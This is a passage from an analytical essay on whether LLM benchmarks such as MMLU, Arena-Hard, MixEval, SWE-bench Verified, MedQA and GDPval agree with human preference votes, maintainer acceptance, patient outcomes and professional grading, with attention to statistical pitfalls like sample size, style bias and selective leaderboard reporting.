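Three papers from 2024 compared MMLU with the Arena and got different results. One of them, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used nine models from well-known families.

| Study | Models | Measure | Agreement between MMLU and the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 | Spearman | 0.56 |
| Spangher and colleagues | 12 | Spearman | 0.85 |
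| Spangher and colleagues | 12 | Pearson | 0.77 |
| Perlitz and colleagues | 20 | Kendall | 0.76 |

Spangher and colleagues don't state how many models went into this comparison, but their p-values imply 12.

These results may not conflict. With nine models, an approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from −0.16 to 0.89, which includes 0.85. Still, someone who read only one of these papers could conclude that MMLU tracks human preference poorly or well, depending on which one they read.

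The choice between scores and ranks can reverse a conclusion. Spangher and colleagues built a short test called MPG from parts of existing benchmarks and reported that it tracked the Arena better than MMLU did. MPG had the higher correlation on scores (0.92, against 0.77 for MMLU) but the lower one on ranks (0.69, against 0.85). A buyer who only wants to know which model is better would care more about the rank correlation.

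Correlations with human preference are also hard to compare between benchmarks if each benchmark has results for different models. Zhao and colleagues give Spearman correlations with the Arena of 0.37 for GPQA, 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, all supposedly for the same nine models. But the exact MT-Bench figure, 0.8286, is impossible with nine models and no ties, though it is possible with six. If the correlations do cover different models, some of the differences between them may be due to which models were included.

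### BenchBench and the choices behind a correlation

Perlitz and colleagues examined such choices across dozens of benchmarks and released BenchBench, a software package for making the comparisons in a standard way.

A benchmark's correlation depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judges how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities. A benchmark's makers could therefore choose whichever reference makes it look best.

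The measured agreement between two benchmarks also depends on how many models are compared. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. In the smallest samples, the standard deviation of tau across random sets of models approached 0.25.

Agreement also falls when the models are close in ability. Perlitz and colleagues found lower correlations for sets of models adjacent in the ranking than for random sets, especially when the sets were small. They also found that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

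Researchers disagree on what counts as "high" agreement. Some require a correlation of 0.8 for both ranks and scores, while others accept 0.7 for ranks. Perlitz and colleagues found that a Kendall's tau of 0.70 typically goes with a Pearson correlation of about 0.81, so the same pair of benchmarks can fail a threshold of 0.8 on tau and pass it on Pearson.

They recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, combining several benchmarks into one reference, and reporting agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They also recommend basing the thresholds for high and low agreement on how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference. Following their advice on models, references and thresholds reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

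The results become more consistent, but not necessarily more informative about whether a benchmark measures what its name claims, because a wide range of models and a blended reference both give more weight to general ability. The threshold for passing is also low, since a benchmark fails only if its agreement is more than one standard deviation below average. If agreement is normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks will pass.

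### MixEval's figures from 2024

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compares 21 benchmarks with Arena ratings from 1 May 2024. It also introduces two new benchmarks, built by matching each of a set of questions people had posted on the web to the most similar question in an existing benchmark. MixEval has 4,000 of the matched benchmark questions, and MixEval-Hard has 1,000 of the harder ones.

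| Benchmark | What it tests | Spearman correlation with the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | Harder questions from many benchmarks | 0.96 |
| MixEval | Questions from many benchmarks | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.58 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.37 |
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | 0.28 |

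Benchmarks that cover many subjects generally correlated better with human preference. Ten of the 13 had a correlation above 0.5, compared with one of the eight that cover a single subject. Resemblance to what users ask can't fully explain the results, because BoolQ correlated poorly even though its questions come from real Google searches, while GSM8K correlated well with only arithmetic word problems. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty also matters.

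A low correlation with human votes is weak evidence against a benchmark's label, as MBPP shows. MBPP had a correlation of 0.83 with HumanEval, another test of short Python programs, so it has fairly good convergent validity as a coding test. Its correlation with the Arena was 0.28, which may only mean that most voters weren't asking for short Python programs.

The votes themselves depend on what people ask. MixEval-Hard agreed with the overall Arena ranking slightly better than the Arena's own English-only ranking did.

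### Ten models from one base

A comparison from October 2026 removes one obvious reason for benchmarks and votes to agree, which is that bigger models do better on both. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same NVIDIA base model, with about 30 billion parameters, and six days to train it into an assistant. They tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks. People at a conference on language models and online then compared the assistants' answers, and the ratings use 795 of their votes. These are some of the correlations, based on ratings without any adjustment for style:

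| Benchmark | What it tests | Spearman correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Requests from real users, scored by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult Arena requests, scored by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23 mixed tasks, labelled reasoning | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
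| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The first five benchmarks meet this threshold, but their order is uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence interval for BBEH's correlation of 0.75 is 0.23 to 0.94.

Some of the agreement doesn't come from the abilities the benchmarks are named for. GPQA Diamond requires a final line with the letter of the answer, and two of the three lowest-rated models left it out of most of their responses. They scored 2.3% and 10.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. People probably disliked these models for related reasons, such as answers that were too short or unfinished, so the 0.77 correlation may have little to do with graduate-level science.

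BBEH's figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. The base model, which hadn't learned to stop at the end of an answer, scored within 10 points of NVIDIA's finished assistant. So the ten models' scores may differ by only a few points, and formatting could account for much of that difference.

The low figure for AIME partly reflects one unusual model. The assistant trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came eighth of ten with voters but solved 66.7% of the problems, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's assistant with its reasoning switched off. Among ten models, a gap of seven places between one model's two rankings lowers Spearman's correlation by 0.30. The Muse Spark-trained assistant reasoned at length before answering, and the arena hid that reasoning. It hit the length limit while still reasoning in 8.6% of its responses, so the arena then asked it for a final answer. AIME may measure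 mathematical ability well and still poorly predict which assistant people prefer.

Huang and colleagues also ran a second stage, in which each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After the first stage, overall benchmark progress and human ratings correlated at 0.73 across the ten models. But the changes in these two measures between stages correlated at −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changes are noisier than levels, so this result could miss a real relationship. Still, developers can't assume from the 0.73 correlation that raising a model's benchmark scores will make people prefer it, or that making people prefer it will raise its scores.

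### Counting only the confident comparisons

A rank correlation treats every difference in rank as real, even when two models are practically tied. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) proposed measures that account for uncertainty in the rankings and used them to evaluate Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues made Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the team sampled 500 of the best across 250 topics. GPT-4 Turbo is also the default judge, which compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

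Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Confidence agreement compares the benchmark with the Arena. Each pair scores 1 if both separate the two models confidently and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either doesn't separate them confidently. If six of ten pairs score 1, one scores −1 and three score 0, the confidence agreement is (6 − 1)/10 = 50%.

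| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

MT-Bench's Spearman correlation with human preference across these 20 models is nearly as high as Arena-Hard's. But MT-Bench can confidently separate fewer than a quarter of the model pairs, so it is much less useful for comparing two particular models.

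The published confidence agreement can't have been calculated exactly as defined. If every pair that Arena-Hard fails to separate counts as 0, its agreement can't exceed its separability of 87.4%, but the published figure is 90.9%. Li and colleagues may have left some pairs out of the average. The contrast with MT-Bench is too large for such omissions to explain, but the percentages aren't shares of all pairs.

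A third measure, the Brier score, penalizes confident mistakes. If voters prefer model A to B, a benchmark that gave A a 90% chance of being better has an error of (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01, while one that gave it 60% has an error of 0.16, although both predicted the right order.

Li and colleagues' best-known figure is a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human preference. The comparison was favourable because they used the Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, the part of the Arena most like Arena-Hard, and adjusted both rankings for style. The correlation with the ordinary English ranking was 93.2%. The correlation also depended on which model acted as judge, falling to 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B.

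Arena-Hard agrees closely with the Arena partly because both draw prompts from the same source and compare whole answers. Judges and voters can also share a bias. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for style, the same instruction slightly lowered the score, from 41.7 to 39.8. Part of the agreement may therefore be a method effect, in Campbell and Fiske's terms.

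### The ceiling set by reliability

Unreliable scores weaken a benchmark's correlation with votes, just as they weaken MuSR's correlations with other benchmarks. Even if a benchmark and the votes measured exactly the same thing, reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 would limit their expected correlation to √(0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.85. If both reliabilities were only 0.50 among a few top models, the limit would be 0.50.

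Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for reliability, so a weak correlation could mean that a benchmark measures something different or that it is merely noisy. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would have a standard error of about 7 points, which could easily reorder ten similar models. Noise may therefore explain part of AIME's weak correlation with votes. Reporting the highest correlation each benchmark's reliability allows, next to its actual correlation, would help readers tell these cases apart.

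### What agreement says about a label

Suppose that a benchmark labelled "reasoning" correlates with votes at 0.80, and that both correlate with a general factor at 0.85. General ability alone would make them correlate at 0.85² = 0.72. The partial correlation, which removes the general factor in the same way as the earlier formula removed model size, is

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

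A partial correlation of 0.28 means that the benchmark and the votes share only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variance that general ability does not explain. A researcher would need about 50 models to distinguish this correlation from zero. It is also sensitive to small errors in the correlations with the general factor. If those were 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and if they were 0.90, it would be slightly negative.

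The remaining correlation need not reflect reasoning either. In Huang and colleagues' data, the median length of a model's answers, which isn't a measure of reasoning, correlated with its rating at 0.78, slightly higher than the figures for GPQA Diamond and BBEH.

The votes also cover many kinds of request. Of the questions that Huang and colleagues could classify, 18% asked for analysis, 15% for an explanation, 13% for facts and 12% for advice. Mathematics made up 12% and reasoning puzzles only 8%, so a model could be excellent at reasoning puzzles and gain very little in the ratings from it.

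High agreement with votes is therefore good evidence that models with high scores tend to give answers these voters like. But agreement, whether high or low, is weak evidence of whether a benchmark measures reasoning. A more informative test would rate models separately on reasoning questions and on other requests, such as writing. A reasoning benchmark should agree better with the reasoning ratings than with the writing ratings, ideally after removing general ability and allowing for the reliability of each. The test would also need enough votes on each kind of question, and voters who can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

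### Answer length and formatting

How informative these correlations are depends on how people vote. In Huang and colleagues' arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The Arena deals with this by style control, which has been the default on its leaderboard since May 2025. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

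log-odds that A beats B = ln 10 × (R_A − R_B)/400 + Σ γₖzₖ

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headers, list items or bold text. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), standardized. The weights, γ, are estimated from the votes. In 2024, the Arena published a weight of 0.249 for length. At that weight, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale should win about 56% of votes between two models with equal ratings.

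In Huang and colleagues' results, style control erased the lead that NVIDIA's assistant had over the best agent-trained model. The two scored 1,182 and 1,161 without style control, and 1,094 and 1,095 with it. Style control also narrowed the gap between the best and worst agent-trained models from 365 points to 208.

The correction is uncertain, though. The estimated weight for length was 0.17 in the first stage and 0.39 in the second, while the weight for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. After the adjustment, ratings still had a 0.72 correlation with answer length.

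It is also unclear how much of the effect of length should be removed. People may prefer a longer answer because it looks thorough or because it contains more of what they need, and the adjustment can't separate these reasons. The lowest-rated model of the first stage, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a median answer length of 61 tokens. After its agent saw the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens and the model's gap to NVIDIA's assistant narrowed from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Its earlier answers may have been too short to be useful. Another model gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so length wasn't the only thing voters cared about.

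### Who votes

People who visit a site for comparing chatbots aren't typical users. Ni and colleagues found that questions on Chatbot Arena were more technical than the questions people post on the web or share from their ChatGPT conversations. Some voters in Huang and colleagues' study were attending a conference on language models, so they probably differed even more from the general public.

An overall rating also hides disagreement between users. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares rankings based on individual users' votes with the overall ranking. By one method the correlation was only 0.04, with 57% of users near or below zero. With Elo ratings it was 0.43. These low correlations could reflect real differences in taste, but they could also reflect noise, because each person casts few votes and this limits how closely their measured ranking can match the overall one. The large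 gap between the two methods suggests that noise is a substantial factor.

### Private tests and access to votes

Developers can also influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few developers, mainly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, tested many unreleased models on the site and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 such models in the month before it released Llama 4.

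Choosing the highest of many ratings inflates the result even if the models are equally good. If 27 identical models each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the published model would correct this over time if the site counted only those votes. If the 27 models differ in quality, picking the one people like best is ordinary product development, and its high rating is deserved. But Singh and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the model on the leaderboard is the one the public can use.

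Access to votes is also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained models on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Since Arena-Hard is made of Arena prompts, this gain could be a general improvement or, like Olmo 3's gain on MuSR's mysteries, familiarity with one kind of test.

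Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than others. They have a stake in the outcome, but that does not account for the 27 private models.

The Arena's organizers disputed the criticism. LayerLens (2025), an evaluation company, describes their reply as putting practicality ahead of purity. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has a practical use, since it gives developers feedback on unfinished models while keeping the models anonymous. They object to letting developers withhold the scores they don't like. They propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private models at a time.

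Selective testing also affects any benchmark validated against the Arena. If some developers' ratings are too high, a benchmark that ranks their models correctly will appear to agree less with human preference, and one that rewards the same habits as the votes will appear to agree more. Researchers could check for this by recalculating the correlation without models from the developers who did the most private testing.

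## Checking benchmarks against professional work and results for users

Votes show which answers people like. A more demanding standard is whether a professional could use a model's work, or whether people make better decisions with the model's help. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmark papers showed that researchers seldom collect such evidence.

The main obstacle to these checks is the amount of skilled people's time they take. Software can test a code change in minutes, but a professional may need an hour to judge one piece of work. Who takes part can also bias the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but a growing number refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the measured speed-up will be too small. METR had also cut the pay from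 $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

When a model does well on a benchmark but badly on an outside measure, the benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after, or it may measure that ability well while the outcome also depends on other things. For example, a spelling test can measure spelling well even if some excellent spellers write poor novels.

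### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. Epoch AI explains that a model gets a description of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. Two sets of tests then check that the patch fixes the issue and that everything else still works. "SWE" stands for software engineering, but the tests don't check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, both of which matter to the maintainers who decide which patches to merge.

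METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first comparison on 18 tasks, most of them much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 points), but METR's staff found that none of the patches they reviewed was fit to merge without changes.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected. In a small check, a valid patch had failed the tests for only one of 27 issues.

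The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' scores on the automated tests were on average 35 points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment, and 24 points higher after it.

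Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and satisfied the maintainers about 23% of the time, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment is rough because a sample of 47 patches is consistent with a true human acceptance rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%. At those extremes the gap would be 16 or 30 points, which is still large. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches and may have been strict.

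How much the gap undermines the benchmark's label depends on why maintainers rejected patches. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Writing code that other people can maintain is part of software engineering, so a benchmark with that label leaves out part of its construct if it doesn't test for this. It may still be valid for the narrower claim that a model can write patches that pass a project's tests. But maintainers rejected other patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests are an imperfect measure of bug fixing too.

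The gap doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. But maintainers were more lenient than usual in one respect, because they ignored the requirement that a patch come with its own tests.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution.

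The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening, but these largely disappeared when it analyzed only models that had been the best of their time.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is designed to score patches by the maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their projects, and that each task took about 40 hours of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each patch earns points on a weighted list of criteria and gets zero if it fails an essential one. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. But a list of criteria can miss problems that a maintainer would notice in a particular patch, so FrontierCode's scores also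 need to be checked against real merge decisions.

### Medical knowledge and advice to the public

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised trial of medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Participants read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache on a night out, then said what might be wrong and what to do about it (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

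The trial had 1,298 British participants and ten scenarios. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any method they normally would, such as an internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and VentureBeat.

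| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47.0% | About 43% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | Not reported |

People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't, and no better at choosing what to do. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of the time when they read the full scenario. This drop was partly due to what people typed. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The share of participants' final answers that named a relevant condition was lower still, by at least 30 percentage points, often because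 people couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

Exam-style scores were a poor guide to these results. The researchers compared the results with the models' accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model's MedQA score was higher than the result for people using it. In some cases, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%. This shows that MedQA overstates how well people will do with a model's help, but three models are too few to show whether it ranks models correctly.

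Results with simulated patients were closer to those with real people but still far too optimistic. The researchers told another language model to play the patient, use everyday words and avoid medical knowledge, and this simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Later simulations were designed to be more realistic. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to simulated patients' messages, which lowered the diagnostic accuracy of three medical models by 16 to 22 points. Human raters found these patients convincing, but that doesn't show that the results predict how real patients would fare. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, acknowledges that real conversations are longer and more varied than its simulated ones.

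Most of the gap in naming conditions fits the second explanation. The models had the knowledge, but the outcome also depended on their getting the facts from people and explaining the answer clearly. MedQA can therefore be a valid test of medical knowledge and still be inadequate evidence that a chatbot can advise the public. But the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average even when given the whole scenario, so part of their weakness at that task had nothing to do with users.

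Ute Schmid, a University of Bamberg professor quoted by heise online, finds the "alone" figures somewhat misleading because experts probably wrote the prompts. The figures are best read as what a model can do with a very good description of the problem. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain may describe it better or worse than someone working from a script. The Decoder adds that the trial included no reasoning models, so its figures may not apply to current chatbots.

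Much of the newer evidence doesn't come from testing members of the public as they use the models. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Trials with doctors have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, but reviews from 2026 find that doctors with a language model do better on average at several diagnostic tasks. How much a model's knowledge helps may therefore depend on how much the user already knows.

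The medical criterion can also be wrong. In a widely reported study, ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, which were 16 versions of each of four cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the four basic cases. The models understated the urgency 17% of the time with the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D, and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. In all the free-text errors, the model recommended same-day care, which was scored as less than an emergency.

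Fraile Navarro and colleagues also asked a doctor to judge 15 of the more contentious answers from across all the cases. The doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of the 15. These cases were deliberately hard, so an ordinary sample would probably show less disagreement, but some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable medical opinions.

### Office work graded by professionals

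OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the kind of work people are paid to do. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Half of the 220 public tasks would take a professional five hours or more.

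Other professionals in the same occupation grade a model by comparing its work with the human expert's, with both unlabeled. Each comparison takes over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per task from each model and had three people grade each attempt. That required 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

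These experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked winners at random. An average over nearly 2,000 comparisons can still be reliable, but a single verdict is weak evidence. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and less often when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. The comparisons also weren't fully blind, since Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

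GDPval is closer to real work than an exam is, but it is still a benchmark, and nobody depended on the results. One practical outcome is how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate it for an expert who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × expert's time

GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than an expert, but with its win rate of 39%, an expert using it would work only 1.12 times as fast overall. An expert using GPT-4o would work more slowly than without it. These overall speeds are calculated, not observed in people at work, and they leave out the harm from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic.

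Time saved also depends on how long checking takes, so the small saving doesn't mean that GDPval mismeasures the quality of the work. But the benchmark leaves out parts of the jobs. Its requests spell out what to do, and it excludes tasks that involve talking to colleagues or using a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A GDPval score is therefore good evidence of how well a model carries out a clear brief, but weaker evidence of how well it would do a whole job, such as an accountant's.

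### Predicting GDPval scores with cheaper tests

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper substitute for GDPval that covers 43 of its occupations. GPT-5-mini played a worker in each occupation and wrote requests for help that would save time, and GPT-5.2 checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. A language model then judged ten models' answers against those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

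Wan and colleagues estimate that writing the requests cost less than $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's tasks. They calculated the GDPval figure from reviewing time and average wages, and have low to medium confidence in it.

Within an occupation, the new benchmark's ranking of the ten models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's. The new benchmarks also predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did in most comparisons, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is promising for a test that is cheap to run. But each comparison used only one general benchmark, whereas Zhu's prediction tests combined many. A good average of general benchmarks might predict GDPval scores better than the new benchmarks do.

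The agreement may also come partly from a shared grading method. Patwardhan and colleagues published expert grades for only three of the ten models, so most of the GDPval scores probably came from an automated grader. If language models graded both sets of answers, a bias toward certain styles would raise the correlation.

A correlation of 0.67 also doesn't show that a benchmark for accountants measures accounting. Wan and colleagues found that models ranked similarly across different kinds of work, so general ability could explain most of the agreement. A better test would check whether the accounting benchmark predicts GDPval's accounting scores more accurately than the nursing benchmark does. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, only five of them public, so this test could detect only a large difference.
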